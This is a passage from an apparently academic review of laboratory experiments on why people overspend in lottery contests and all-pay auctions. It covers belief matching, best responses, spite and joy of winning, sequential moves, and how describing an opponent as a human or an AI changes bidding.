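Every figure in the first column is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but only the rival's expected effort and the puzzles remain significant in the second. Students who solved none of the three puzzles spent $4.38 on average, compared with $2.56 for those who solved all three. Sheremeta concludes that impulsiveness is the most important cause of excess effort.

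That conclusion may be too strong. The figure for the empty prize fell from 21 cents to 7, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could still be 21. The measures together explain only a quarter of the variation in effort. Impulsiveness also doesn't rule out a taste for winning. Students who solved fewer puzzles also spent more on the empty prize and made more competitive choices. Impulsive people may want to win no more than anyone else but find it harder to hold back. If so, a regression that holds impulsiveness constant will understate how much the wish to win matters.

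It's also unclear how much the puzzles measure impulsiveness rather than skill at arithmetic. Scores on the mathematics test predicted almost nothing once the puzzles were included, which favours impulsiveness. But the students heard the instructions read aloud and answered a quiz before choosing, so they had plenty of time to think.

The link with the rival's expected effort is hard to explain if players best respond. Most players who expect more than the equilibrium effort should cut back, but the students spent more. Joy of winning and spite raise the level of expected rival effort at which players should start to cut back, but beyond that level they should still do so. The regression cannot show whether students spent more because they expected more, or expected the rival to do what they had just done.

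### Identical equilibria and scattered efforts

In the newest test, *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026) studied contests in which a loser's payoff depends on who wins. A firm that fails to get a licence, for example, may be worse off if its closest competitor gets it. Kovenock and colleagues proved that some three-player contests of this kind have the same equilibrium as an ordinary lottery contest with suitably chosen prizes and budgets, then ran both in the laboratory to compare behaviour.

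In each group of three, the two players with more at stake overspent in the ordinary contest but stayed close to equilibrium in the version where it mattered who won. The third player overspent in both. Total effort was clearly above equilibrium only in the ordinary contest. A fixed joy of winning should add the same amount to the prize in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. Either people enjoy winning more in some contests than in others with equivalent incentives, or part of the overspending comes from how they understand the contest.

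*Contests with network-based externalities*, by Boosey and Brown, studies a similar setting, in which the prize also helps or harms losers connected to the winner. Participants overspent considerably, and Boosey and Brown think a joy of winning that differs from person to person may explain the pattern.

Masiliunas and colleagues argue that differences in taste do not explain why effort varies so much between people in the same position. In their standard contest, choices were spread over the whole range from 1 to 16, and only 7 per cent were at the equilibrium effort of 4, about as many as random choice would produce. They simulated many mixtures of players who cared only about money and players who differed in their attitudes to risk, concern for others and joy of winning. Some of these preferences could explain why average effort is above equilibrium, but no mixture reproduced the spread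 of choices. In their experiment, effort varied much less and came close to equilibrium when participants knew the rival's effort and shared the prize.

Preferences can produce more varied efforts if players also hold different beliefs about their rivals. With a prize of $8 and a joy of winning worth another $8, every effort from $0 to $4 is a best response to some belief about the rival's effort. The combination could explain the many choices between $2 and $4, which beliefs alone cannot explain. It could also explain why the same person spends very different amounts from one round to the next, which a stable taste for winning cannot explain by itself.

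## Whether beliefs about rivals are wrong, and whether players act on them

The explanations differ over what players expect of a rival and how they respond. If mistaken beliefs caused excess effort, players would mispredict their rivals' effort and best respond to those predictions. If imprecise choice or a desire for something besides the prize money caused it, players could predict correctly and still spend more than the best response.

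Experimenters can measure players' beliefs by asking them what they expect a rival to spend and paying them for accuracy. In the two-player lottery contests where they have done so, participants predicted their rivals' spending fairly well but did not best respond to their predictions. They spent more when they expected the rival to spend more, even where the best response was to spend less.

### Accurate predictions of out-of-equilibrium effort

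*Behavior in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Waligora 2016) reports two such experiments, run with Bettina Rockenbach at the University of Cologne. In the first, students played 20 rounds of a lottery contest against the same rival for a prize of 20 tokens, worth about 44 cents. Each had 20 tokens a round and could spend any whole number of them. The equilibrium effort was 5 tokens. Students also predicted their rival's effort while choosing their own. An exact prediction earned 4 extra tokens, and the bonus shrank to nothing if the prediction was off by more than 3.

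In the standard version, 58 students spent 6.48 tokens on average, 30 per cent more than in equilibrium. They predicted their rival's effort exactly in 36.7 per cent of cases and to within 3 tokens in 77.9 per cent. Their average error fell from 3.13 tokens in the first five rounds to 1.81 in the last five. Most seem to have based their predictions on the previous round, since 44.2 per cent of predictions repeated the rival's last effort and 68.9 per cent were within one token of it. Lim and colleagues had assumed that players form expectations this way, but nobody had tested the assumption in contests.

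Bruner and colleagues had 188 students each play one lottery contest for a prize of 8 tokens, worth $4. Each student had 10 tokens to spend, and the equilibrium effort was 2. The students then played a similar contest in teams of two. Afterwards they guessed what each opponent had spent, earning a token for each exact guess. They saw no results until the end of the session, so they had no chance to learn from them before guessing.

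The table compares what participants spent with what they expected their rivals to spend. The Cologne figures come from a second version of the contest, in which 56 students also had a payoff calculator.

| Contest | Equilibrium effort | Mean effort | Mean effort expected of the rival | Best response to that expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waligora, prize of 20 | 5 | 6.86 | 7.27 | 4.8 |
| Bruner and colleagues, individuals, prize of 8 | 2 | 4.01 | 3.87 | 1.7 |
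| Bruner and colleagues, teams, prize of 8 | 2 | 3.80 | 4.32 | 1.6 |

On average, participants expected their rivals to spend much more than the equilibrium amount, and they were nearly right. If they had best responded to those beliefs, they would have spent slightly less than the equilibrium amount. Instead, they spent 37 per cent more than the equilibrium amount in the Cologne contest and about twice the equilibrium amount in the other two.

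Guesses can be accurate on average even when many individual guesses are far off. Bruner and colleagues paid only for exact guesses, so a participant who knew how the group behaved would have named the most common effort, which was 4. Many guessed something else, and the guesses had a standard deviation of 1.85. But individual errors cannot explain the excess effort either, because the best response to any prediction, however wrong, was never more than 5 tokens in Cologne or 2 in the American contest.

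### Effort that rises with the prediction

A Cologne student who expected the rival to spend 5 tokens should have spent 5, one who expected 10 should have spent 4, and one who expected 15 should have spent 2. Instead, average effort rose almost one for one with the expected effort. Students most often spent exactly what they expected the rival to spend, which Rockenbach and Waligora call belief matching. This was also true among students who expected more than 5, so the pattern does not just come from pairs who had settled into equilibrium.

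Imprecise choice does not explain belief matching. In the standard version, students expected the rival to spend 10 on 138 occasions. Against such a rival, spending 5 earns about 1.7 tokens on average and spending 10 earns nothing, yet students chose 10 about three times as often as 5. Both are round numbers, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the difference. Since 5 earns more than 10 whatever the rival does, a quantal response model cannot predict that students choose 10 more often, even if they were unsure of their predictions.

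Bruner and colleagues found a similar pattern among students who played only once. They fitted a curve relating each student's effort to the effort the student expected from a rival, controlling for attitudes to risk and loss, impulsiveness and several other measures. The last column shows how effort changes along that curve.

| Expected effort of the rival | Best response | Change in effort along the fitted curve, compared with expecting 2 |
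|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | +1.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | +1.7 |
| 8 | 0 | +1.7 |

Bruner and colleagues' fitted curve peaks when the expected effort is about 7, just before the point at which a player should stay out altogether, whereas the theoretical best response peaks at 2. They describe the curve as consistent with the best-response function, presumably because both rise and then bend downwards. Few students expected more than 7, so nearly all of them were on the rising part of the curve. In the team contest, effort also rose with the expected effort, and the curve had no statistically significant bend.

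The link between expected effort and a player's own effort is probably weaker for any one person than the Cologne averages suggest. In a later chapter, Waligora combined the calculator version with a contest in which players competed to avoid losing 20 tokens, and estimated that effort rose by 0.40 tokens for each extra token expected. This estimate takes into account how each person's effort changed from round to round, whereas average effort at each expectation also reflects differences between people, since someone who habitually spends a lot may habitually expect a lot. Even so, the estimate implies that players spend 4 tokens more when the effort they expect rises from 5 to 15, although the best response is to spend 3 tokens less.

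The best response did have some influence on effort. When students in the standard version changed their effort, they closed an estimated 23 per cent of the gap between their last effort and the best response, and 36 per cent of the gap between their last effort and the effort they expected from their rival.

A taste for winning can explain belief matching only if it grows with the effort a player expects. A player who values winning at w on top of the prize V best responds to an expected effort of y by spending √((V + w)y) − y. This equals y only when V + w = 4y. In the Cologne contest, a student who expects 10 and spends 10 acts as if the prize were worth 40 instead of 20, and one who expects 15 and spends 15 acts as if it were worth 60. A student who always valued it at 40 would spend nearly the same amount whatever they expected: 9.1, 10 and 9.5 in response to expected efforts of 5, 10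 and 15. A fixed amount of spite fails in the same way. Rockenbach and Waligora also calculated best responses for players who dislike inequality, and those did not fit the data either.

So a fixed preference that everyone shares cannot produce belief matching. Matching could arise if the people who most want to win expect the most effort from their rivals, or if expecting a rival to try hard makes people want to win more. Players may also copy the number they expect their rival to choose.

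Asking for predictions could itself encourage people to match them, or people could choose an effort first and then report a prediction to go with it. To check, Rockenbach and Waligora reanalysed two earlier experiments, by Abbink and colleagues and by Ahn and colleagues, in which pairs competed repeatedly for 1,000 tokens without being asked for predictions. The matching pattern also appears in those data, assuming each player expected the rival to repeat the last round's effort.

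Players may also match a rival's high effort to punish the rival and discourage more of the same. If so, matching should become less common towards the last round, when there is no future behaviour left to influence, but it became slightly more common. Schier and Waligora also found a nearly linear response in contests that people played only once.

### Showing players the best response

The calculator was meant to test whether students matched because they could not work out anything better. It let a student enter any effort for the rival and see the chance of winning and the expected payoff from every possible effort of their own. All but three of the 56 students used it, mostly in the first three rounds, when they took 52 seconds over each decision, compared with 12 seconds in the standard version. Yet exact best responses made up 15.0 per cent of their choices, compared with 15.4 per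 cent without the calculator, and matching was slightly more pronounced.

The share of students who meant to best respond was probably even lower than 15 per cent. In whole tokens, 5 is the best response to every expected rival effort from 3 to 8, so a student who chose 5 because they liked the number would often have best responded by accident.

The calculator may have had little effect because it showed students how little was at stake. A student who expected a rival to spend 7 would have seen that spending 5 earned only a third of a token more than spending 7, or less than one cent. More was at stake for students who expected a rival to spend heavily. Against a rival who spends 15, spending 15 loses 5 tokens on average and spending 2 gains a little, a difference of about 12 cents. These students strayed furthest from the best response.

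In Rockenbach and Waligora's second experiment, 236 students played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 tokens, worth 37 cents. The equilibrium effort was 25. Students first predicted their rival's effort, and half of them then saw three suggestions: the effort with the highest expected payoff, the effort that would earn the same expected payoff as the rival (matching the predicted effort), and the effort that maximised the chance of winning (spending everything). Each suggestion showed the chance of winning and the payoffs from winning and losing. Students could click on one or enter another number. A student who expected 50, for example, would see that 21 was the most profitable effort, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, and that 50 gave an even chance.

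Some students faced the same rival throughout, and others got a new one at random from a group of six. The table's matching column excludes pairs who were in equilibrium or colluding.

| Version | Mean effort | Exact best responses | Exact matching | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rival, no suggestions | 34.7 | 2.8% | 12.2% | 15.1% |
| Changing rivals, no suggestions | 38.0 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
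| Same rival, suggestions | 28.4 | 20.9% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| Changing rivals, suggestions | 33.6 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

Among students with changing rivals, displaying the most profitable effort made exact best responses nine times as common, so some students had been failing to find them. But students who saw it still chose a different effort more than three quarters of the time, and the share who followed it stayed at about 20 per cent through all 30 rounds. Ignoring it cost little, since a student who expected a rival to spend 50 and also spent 50 gave up only about 3 cents on average.

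Some participants may have clicked on the best response because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Rockenbach and Waligora argue that the other two suggestions would then have become more popular too, but they barely did.

In the second experiment, "matching" describes the students' choices only loosely. Without suggestions, students copied the expected effort exactly in only 11 or 12 per cent of cases, though an exact copy is less likely with 101 numbers to choose from instead of 21. In every version, more than half of the choices followed none of the rules that Rockenbach and Waligora tested. Average effort still rose in a nearly straight line with the expected effort, and the rise was only a little less steep when students could see the best response.

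Whether students faced the same rival or changing ones had no significant effect on average effort or on how often they best responded. But five of the 29 pairs who stayed together and saw no suggestions colluded. Each player spent one token or none and expected the rival to do the same. Their beliefs were correct and far below equilibrium, but they did not best respond, which would have meant spending 9 against a rival who spent 1. Such pairs lower the averages for students who kept the same rival, so the excess among the other pairs was larger than it appears in the table.

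### Unequal costs

When two players are equal, matching the rival's spending also gives an even chance of winning, so players who match could want equal spending or equal chances. Rockenbach and Waligora separated these motives by giving one player more lottery tickets for each token. Another 178 students, all with the calculator, played these unequal contests for a prize of 20. The table shows best responses to the rival's average effort.

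| Tickets per token, favoured : disadvantaged | Equilibrium effort of each | Favoured player: mean effort | Favoured player: best response | Disadvantaged player: mean effort | Disadvantaged player: best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 2 | 5 | 7.01 | 5.0 | 6.54 | 4.0 |
| 2 : 1 | 4 | 6.53 | 4.6 | 4.97 | 3.1 |
| 4 : 1 | 3 | 5.55 | 3.7 | 4.79 | 0 |

In the 4 : 1 contest, favoured players who wanted equal chances would spend a quarter of what they expected the rival to spend, and disadvantaged players would spend four times as much. About 18 per cent of favoured players' choices and 4 per cent of disadvantaged players' choices came within one token of this. Matching the rival's expected spending was more common, at 31 and 23 per cent, and gives a favoured player an 80 per cent chance of winning. The 3 : 2 contest was the only one in which many players aimed for roughly equal chances,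 and there equal spending comes close to giving equal chances.

Disadvantaged players in the 4:1 contest bought no tickets about a third of the time. Buying none was the best response for anyone who expected the rival to spend 5 or more tokens, and simply copying the rival would not produce it. When they competed, they spent about 7 tokens on average. Against a favoured player who spent the average amount, they would have won about one time in four and lost more than 2 tokens a round.

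Rockenbach and Waligora conclude that a desire to win drives matching, noting that favoured players in the 4 : 1 contest spent, on average, 2.2 times what they expected their rival to spend. That figure exaggerates the gap because it averages individual ratios, so a few players who expected very little can raise it sharply. Someone who expected 1 token and spent 5, for example, has a ratio of 5. The average efforts of the two sides, 5.55 and 4.79, were much closer.

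It is also not always a mistake for a favoured player to spend more when they expect more effort from the rival. With four tickets to the rival's one, the best response keeps rising until the rival spends all 20 tokens. But it never exceeds 5 tokens, a quarter of the prize, and favoured players spent more than that on average in all three contests. A desire to win would explain this, as would a habit of starting from the rival's expected effort and adding a little to be safe.

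### What players told their teammates

Bruner and colleagues used their team contest to learn what participants were thinking. Each person proposed an effort to a teammate and wrote a message arguing for it. After reading the other's message, each made a final choice, and the computer picked one of the two choices as the team's effort. Both teammates paid that amount and received 8 tokens if the team won, so they had the same interests and a reason to explain themselves honestly. Two research assistants sorted the 188 messages into categories, which could overlap.

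One assistant counted 26 messages that tried to guess what the other team would spend, and the other counted 30. That is only about 15 per cent, although a player has to think about the rival's effort to best respond to it. Rasooly's participants had mentioned the opponent's strategy even less often in an all-pay auction. One student reasoned as theory assumes, proposing 2 tokens as cheap with a good chance of reward and expecting the other team to do the same. But if anything, the students who tried to guess the other team's effort spent slightly more than others in the individual contest. Many more messages, 85 or 139 depending on the assistant, weighed the cost of tokens against the chance of winning, and their writers did not spend significantly less than other participants.

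Messages that stressed winning without considering the cost best predicted high effort. Their writers spent 1.9 tokens more than others in the individual contest and proposed 2.4 more for the team, after allowing for the other measures. These differences are large when the prize is 8 tokens, but the assistants put only 22 and 29 messages in this category. If about 15 per cent of participants spend 1.9 tokens more, average effort rises by about 0.3 tokens, a small part of the 2.0-token excess over equilibrium. Other participants may have wanted to win just as much without writing it down.

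The messages contain almost no sign of spite. Each assistant found only one message about earning more than the other team, and they chose different ones. In the published version of the study, Bruner and colleagues add that only one participant showed competitive preferences, and that 25 per cent spent something on a prize of zero, compared with 47 per cent in Sheremeta's 2016 experiment.

Bruner and colleagues conclude that excess effort comes partly from expecting the rival to overspend and partly from a strong desire to win. But for a player who best responds, expecting the rival to overspend raises effort only if winning is worth more than the prize money, and then only slightly. If winning is worth 8 tokens more than the prize, expecting the rival to spend 4 tokens instead of 2 raises the best response from 3.7 to 4.0. The same change in expectation raises effort by 1.1 tokens on the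 curve that Bruner and colleagues fitted.

### When the best response is to give up

An experiment about cheating shows what happens when a rival spends so much that competing is no longer profitable. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, studied teams of a contestant, who exerted effort, and a manager, who did not. Both said whether they wanted the team to cheat, and the computer carried out one of their choices. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort but could lead to a fine, which the contestant either paid alone or shared with the manager. After learning which teams had cheated, the two contestants chose their efforts, and the teams divided a prize of 90 accordingly.

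Each contestant kept two thirds of the team's share, and so was in effect competing for 60. The equilibrium effort was 15 if both teams or neither had cheated, and 13.3 if only one had. No belief about the rival could justify spending more than 15. Yet average effort was between 16.5 and 18.9 in all four versions of the experiment, which differed in the size of the fine and who paid it. The 124 contestants each faced the same rival for 20 rounds, so they had plenty of time to learn what to expect.

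Wu and Bayer compared each contestant's effort with the best response to what the rival actually spent in the same round, without asking for predictions. When the best response was between 13 and 15, effort was fairly close to it. The gap was widest when the best response was close to zero, which Wu and Bayer attribute to rivals who spent extremely high amounts. A contestant should give up once the rival spends 60 if neither team has cheated, or 30 if only the rival's team has.

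The comparison may make contestants look less sensible than they were, because they chose without knowing their rival's effort. Someone who expected the usual 15 and met a sudden 60 would appear to have overspent, even if their effort was the best response to a reasonable expectation. But this explanation covers only the first such round if players expect a rival to repeat the last round's effort, as most of the Cologne students did. Wu and Bayer saw the same pairs repeatedly return to very high effort, and describe these episodes as feuds. The contestants were dividing the prize, not competing for it in a lottery, and could see after every round what it had cost them.

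## What players do when the rival's effort is known

When players predict a rival's effort, they may report a number that fits their own choice. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling them what the rival will spend. If people exert excess effort because they mispredict their rivals, the excess should then disappear. In lottery contests, much of it remains. It nearly disappears when players know the rival's effort and also share the prize instead of drawing lots for it, but probably not because their beliefs have improved.

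### Announcing the rival's effort

Masiliunas and colleagues studied why so few people chose the equilibrium effort of 4 in a two-player contest for 16 tokens. A player can miss the equilibrium by expecting the wrong effort from the rival or by failing to work out the best response. Their experiment made it easier to predict the rival's effort and to work out the best response, first separately and then together.

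The 244 participants, students in Maastricht, had 16 tokens a round and had to spend at least one. In the standard version, they played a lottery contest against one another in changing pairs. Another version divided the prize in proportion to effort, which made the best response easier to find because nobody had to reason about chances. To make the rival predictable, a computer took the rival's place, and its effort appeared on the screen before the participant chose. The computer kept the same effort for ten rounds and then switched to another. Everyone played four blocks of ten rounds, and the first five rounds of each block were unpaid practice.

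The table covers the paid rounds in the second half of the experiment. It includes another version, described below, in which a person with very little freedom of choice replaced the computer.

| Prize | Rival | Participants | Exact best responses | Within 1 token of the best response | Efforts above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Person, effort unknown | 54 | 7.0% | 26.3% | 60.2% |
| Shared | Person, effort unknown | 54 | 12.0% | 31.3% | 62.8% |
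| Lottery | Computer, effort known | 44 | 22.5% | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Shared | Computer, effort known | 44 | 65.2% | 83.6% | 16.1% |
| Shared | Restricted person, effort known | 24 | 50.4% | 74.6% | 23.3% |

Even a sensible participant would often miss the exact best response if they could not see the rival's effort. The share of efforts above 4 is a fairer comparison, because 4 earns more than any higher effort whatever the rival spends. Someone choosing at random would go above 4 three times in four. In the lottery contest, announcing the rival's effort lowered the share of efforts above 4 only from 60.2 to 51.4 per cent, so most of these choices cannot have come from mispredicting the rival.

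Participants' typical replies to the computer show what they were doing instead:

| Computer's effort | Best response | Median reply, lottery | Median reply, shared prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the lottery, people mostly matched or slightly outspent the computer until it spent more than 10, and then usually bought only one token. Each median comes from at most eleven people, which may be why the median reply to 14 looks out of place. Still, the matching resembles the belief matching that Rockenbach and Waligora found in Cologne, and here participants knew what the computer spent, so they cannot have invented a prediction to fit their own choice. They also had no reason to punish a computer or teach it to spend less.

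Matching the rival's effort could be expensive. Against a computer that spent 10 tokens, replying with 11 lost 2.6 tokens on average, while replying with 3 gained 0.7. A fixed joy of winning does not fit the replies well either. Someone who valued winning at an extra 16 tokens should have spent between 6 and 8 against every rival effort from 4 to 16, and would not have given up when the rival spent 12.

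### Whether the difficulty of the contest is the cause

Efforts in the shared contest against the computer were close to what equilibrium theory predicts. Participants' average distance from the best response also fell, from 1.59 tokens in the first block to 0.60 in the last. Masiliunas and colleagues conclude that bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work out what to do, causes the wide scatter of effort in ordinary contests.

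Knowing the rival's effort must have reduced the number of efforts above 4 by making the problem smaller. A participant who knows that the rival will spend 8 has 16 payoffs to compare, instead of the 256 for all combinations of the two efforts. Correcting beliefs cannot explain the reduction, because no belief about the rival's effort justifies spending more than 4.

With a shared prize, a participant could find the most profitable effort by trial and error. Against a computer that always spent 8, efforts of 3, 4, 5 and 8 left 17.4, 17.3, 17.2 and 16 tokens every round. In the lottery, an effort of 3 left either 29 or 13, depending on luck. In later work, Masiliūnas treats changes in rivals' effort, along with the luck of the draw, as noise that slows learning. The computer's effort was both known and constant for ten rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing the effort or facing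 a constant one helped more.

Differences in skill also suggest that people did worse in the lottery because it was harder. In the lottery against the computer, each extra correct answer on an eight-question test of probability skills was associated with efforts about 0.65 tokens closer to the best response. Participants with higher scores also seemed less inclined to copy the computer, although the evidence for this is weaker. Risk aversion does not explain the worse performance. It should have made people in the lottery spend less against a high-spending computer than people who shared the prize, but if anything they spent more.

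But the two changes to the contest also removed possible motives for spending more. Sharing the prize removes the joy of winning, since nobody wins, and playing a computer leaves nobody to spite. If participants had both motives, either change alone would leave one in place, and people would go on spending more than 4 until both changes were made, which is roughly the pattern in the results.

One of Masiliunas and colleagues' two replies is the version with a restricted human rival, who had to spend each of four preset amounts for ten rounds and could choose only their order. Participants shared the prize with this rival and knew what the rival would spend. Spiteful participants could still have lowered the rival's earnings by spending more, yet only 23.3 per cent of efforts were above 4. Best responses were less common than against the computer, as we would expect if some participants were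 spiteful, but with only 24 people the difference could be due to chance.

Sharing the prize did not help on its own. When participants shared it with an unrestricted rival whose effort they did not know, 62.8 per cent of efforts were above 4. Joy of winning cannot explain those efforts, because nobody won, and the version with the restricted rival suggests that spite was weak. Difficulty is therefore the most likely cause of the excess effort when the rival was unrestricted.

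A weakness of the argument is that people may feel no spite towards a rival who had no say in how much to spend. A rival who freely chose to spend heavily could provoke more. Participants also never played a lottery contest against a human rival whose effort they knew, so the experiment cannot show how much a wish to beat another person raises effort when there is a winner.

### A reply to every possible effort

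Herrmann and Orzen came closer to that missing case by asking participants how they would respond to each effort that a rival might choose. The answers give a response curve for each person, and its shape should depend on what the person wants.

The next table gives the preferred reply of three kinds of player in a lottery contest for a prize of 100 points. The spiteful player is as pleased when the rival loses a point as when they gain one themselves. The envious player minds being a point behind the rival as much as losing a point, but does not mind being ahead.

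| Rival's effort | Cares only about money | Spiteful | Envious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 20.7 | 50.0 | 20.7 |
| 75 | 11.6 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 41.4 | 0 |

Spiteful and envious players both spend too much against a rival who spends little, so either motive can produce excess effort in an ordinary contest. When the rival spends a lot, the spiteful player still wants to keep the prize from the rival, but the envious player gives up early, because a rival who has spent 75 to win a prize of 100 is not far ahead. The envious player's reply to a rival effort y is √(2y(V − y)) − y, where V is the prize, and it falls to zero once y reaches two thirds of V.

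Herrmann and Orzen took the motive to be spite, not fairness, but response curves cannot separate spite from joy of winning, since both have the same effect in a lottery contest. A person who copies the rival would have a straight line, which neither motive produces. When the rival's possible efforts are listed in rising order, people may be tempted to give rising answers, so collecting replies one at a time is a useful check.

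### Moving after the rival

When players take turns, whoever moves last sees what the others have spent. In theory, the order does not change how much two equal players spend. If the first spends x, the second's best response brings the total to √(Vx). The first player therefore earns √(Vx) − x on average, which is highest at V/4, the same effort as when both choose at once. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, report that a 2009 experiment by Fonseca supported this prediction, with equal players spending about as much when they took turns as when they did not.

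With three players, the order of moves does matter. In a contest for 240, players who all choose at once spend 53.3 each and earn 26.7 on average. If one player moves first, that player should spend 90, because the other two will then cut back to 45 each. The first player earns 30 on average. Total spending should also rise with the number of turns.

Nelson and Ryvkin tested this with 333 students in Florida, who played 25 rounds in changing groups of three and always moved in the same position. The table shows averages for the last five rounds, and its last column shows the best response to the average total that the two rivals spent.

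| Order of moves | Total in equilibrium | Total observed | Effort of those who moved last | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 160 | 240 | 79.9 | 36.0 |
| One, then two together | 180 | 210 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| Two together, then one | 180 | 197 | 62.0 | 44.9 |
| One after another | 189 | 182 | 68.5 | 51.7 |

Total spending fell as the number of turns rose, the opposite of the prediction. Players who moved last and could see everything their rivals had spent still exceeded the best response by about 17 points, compared with 44 points when all three players moved at once. Knowing the rivals' effort therefore seems to remove more than half of the excess here. The comparison is rough, because the best response to an average is not the average of the best responses.

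In Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista's two-player contest, second movers also spent far more than a quarter of their prize, which is more than the best response to any first move.

Players who moved last also barely reacted to what they saw. In the curves Nelson and Ryvkin fitted, rivals' efforts explained at most 2.5 per cent of the variation in later movers' efforts. When two players moved first, the fitted reply was 68 points if those two spent nothing, 75 if they spent 60 each and 69 if they spent 120 each. The best response to 120 each is to stay out. Nelson and Ryvkin describe the replies as aggressive and think that reciprocity explains them, with later movers matching rivals who seem too greedy. But almost none of the estimated effects are statistically significant, and a nearly flat curve is weak evidence of matching. It fits equally well with players who choose their effort out of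 habit and take little notice of their rivals.

Nelson and Ryvkin estimate that players who moved simultaneously valued winning itself at about 120 points, on top of the prize of 240. If the last movers had felt the same joy of winning, they should have spent about 85 after two joint first movers and 89 in the fully sequential contest. Their actual efforts correspond to an extra value of only about 50. A stable taste for winning should not shrink by more than half because the rivals' efforts have become visible, so some of the apparent taste for winning in ordinary contests is probably something else.

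Beliefs do matter for the players who move first, because they have to anticipate the replies. In the contest where one player moves before the other two, and assuming that winning is worth an extra 120 to everyone, the first player should spend 135 if the others will best respond, but only 72 if they will reply as the participants in this experiment did. First movers spent 80. Nobody asked them what they expected, but they seem to have learned that the others would not back down, and this accurate out-of-equilibrium belief would explain why they spent so much less than equilibrium predicts.

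### Robot rivals

In *Rent-seeking and competitive preferences* (Cox, 2017), some participants played a standard two-player contest and others faced a computerised player. Average spending was the same in both, although people who overspend to hurt a rival should spend less against a machine. However, replacing the person with a robot affected impulsive and reflective participants differently, so opposite changes may have partly cancelled out. Impulsive participants' responses to the rival's effort were also more likely to differ in shape from the theoretical best response.

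This is hard to reconcile with the view that spite is the main cause of excess effort in lottery contests. Joy of winning remains a possible cause, since a person can enjoy beating a machine.

People do sometimes back down when a machine does well. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) studied people who did real work alongside a robot. People worked less hard as the robot improved when its improvement reduced what they could expect to earn, as it does in a contest. Their model assumes that people compare their earnings with what they expected to earn. People in the lottery contests may have tried to keep up for longer partly because spending tokens, unlike real work of this kind, is not tiring.

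### Learning part of the rival's effort

In many real contests, players learn what a rival has spent so far and then decide whether to spend more. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied this in an all-pay auction with two rounds of bidding. The higher total bid won 20 dirhams, and both players paid their full bids. The 180 students who took part, in Abu Dhabi, could each spend up to 40 dirhams and met a new opponent each time.

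Between the two rounds of bidding, participants learned either the opponent's exact first bid, whether it was higher than their own, or whether it had reached a threshold of 5 or 10. In equilibrium, the two players together spend the value of the prize on average, whatever feedback they receive. Participants spent 7 to 9 per cent more than that, and the amount did not differ significantly between the kinds of feedback.

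About 10 per cent of participants' total bids exceeded the prize, so they lost money even if they won. A player can reach such a total through two sensible decisions, although no belief would justify bidding it all at once. Suppose that each player first bids 5, expecting the other to bid nothing. Neither can get the 5 back, and they are level, so the rest of the contest is an ordinary all-pay auction for the prize of 20. In equilibrium each adds a random amount between 0 and 20, which brings their total bid above 20 one time in four.

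The mistaken expectation in the first round is then enough to produce bids above the prize. The mistake is easy to make because, in equilibrium, one player must bid nothing at first while the other may bid something, and the players have no way of knowing which of them is which.

The data partly fit this account. When players knew each other's exact first bids, the chance of exceeding the prize rose with the smaller of the two first bids about as fast as the theory predicts. But participants who had already spent more were less likely to stop, even though money already lost should not affect that decision. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because one has already paid.

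Players who were ahead also kept spending more than equilibrium predicts. Suppose one player has bid 10 and the other nothing. In equilibrium each adds nothing half the time. According to the fitted curves, the player who was behind added nothing about 48 per cent of the time, close to the prediction, but the leader did so only about 15 per cent of the time.

### What people hear about an artificial rival

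*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports the same habit of raising while ahead in a much larger experiment. Ferraz and Houf wanted to separate the effect of facing a machine from the effect of how the rival is described. Their 1,395 participants, recruited online in the UK, each played 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction against the same opponent for a prize of 100 points.

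Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far. Either player could raise at any time, but only the player who was behind could end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for 10 seconds. Both then paid their own last bid. This creates a trap, because a player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by conceding but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same kind of choice.

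The opponent was another participant or one of two AI agents, both trained on the play of 206 human pairs. One agent imitated typical human decisions, and the other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well. Before playing, some participants read that they would face a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained to play optimally, or "an AI". Others read that two of these were equally likely, or only that they had "an opponent". Every description was true, but each type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effect of the opponent separately from the effect of the description.

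When participants faced a human opponent they knew nothing about, the median pair's winning bids averaged 56.2 points. The table shows how this average changed.

| | Change in the median price, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Description names a human as certain or possible | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Description names an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Description names "an AI" | −3.2 | not distinguishable from zero |
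| Description names an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Opponent is the imitating agent | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Opponent is the optimising agent | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

The two descriptions that mattered moved prices in opposite directions, by 15.5 points in all, although the opponent did not change. They changed how often people who were already ahead raised again, but not how often people answered a rival's bid. Those already ahead raised about 0.6 more times per round when told the opponent might be human, and 0.7 fewer times when told it might be an optimising machine.

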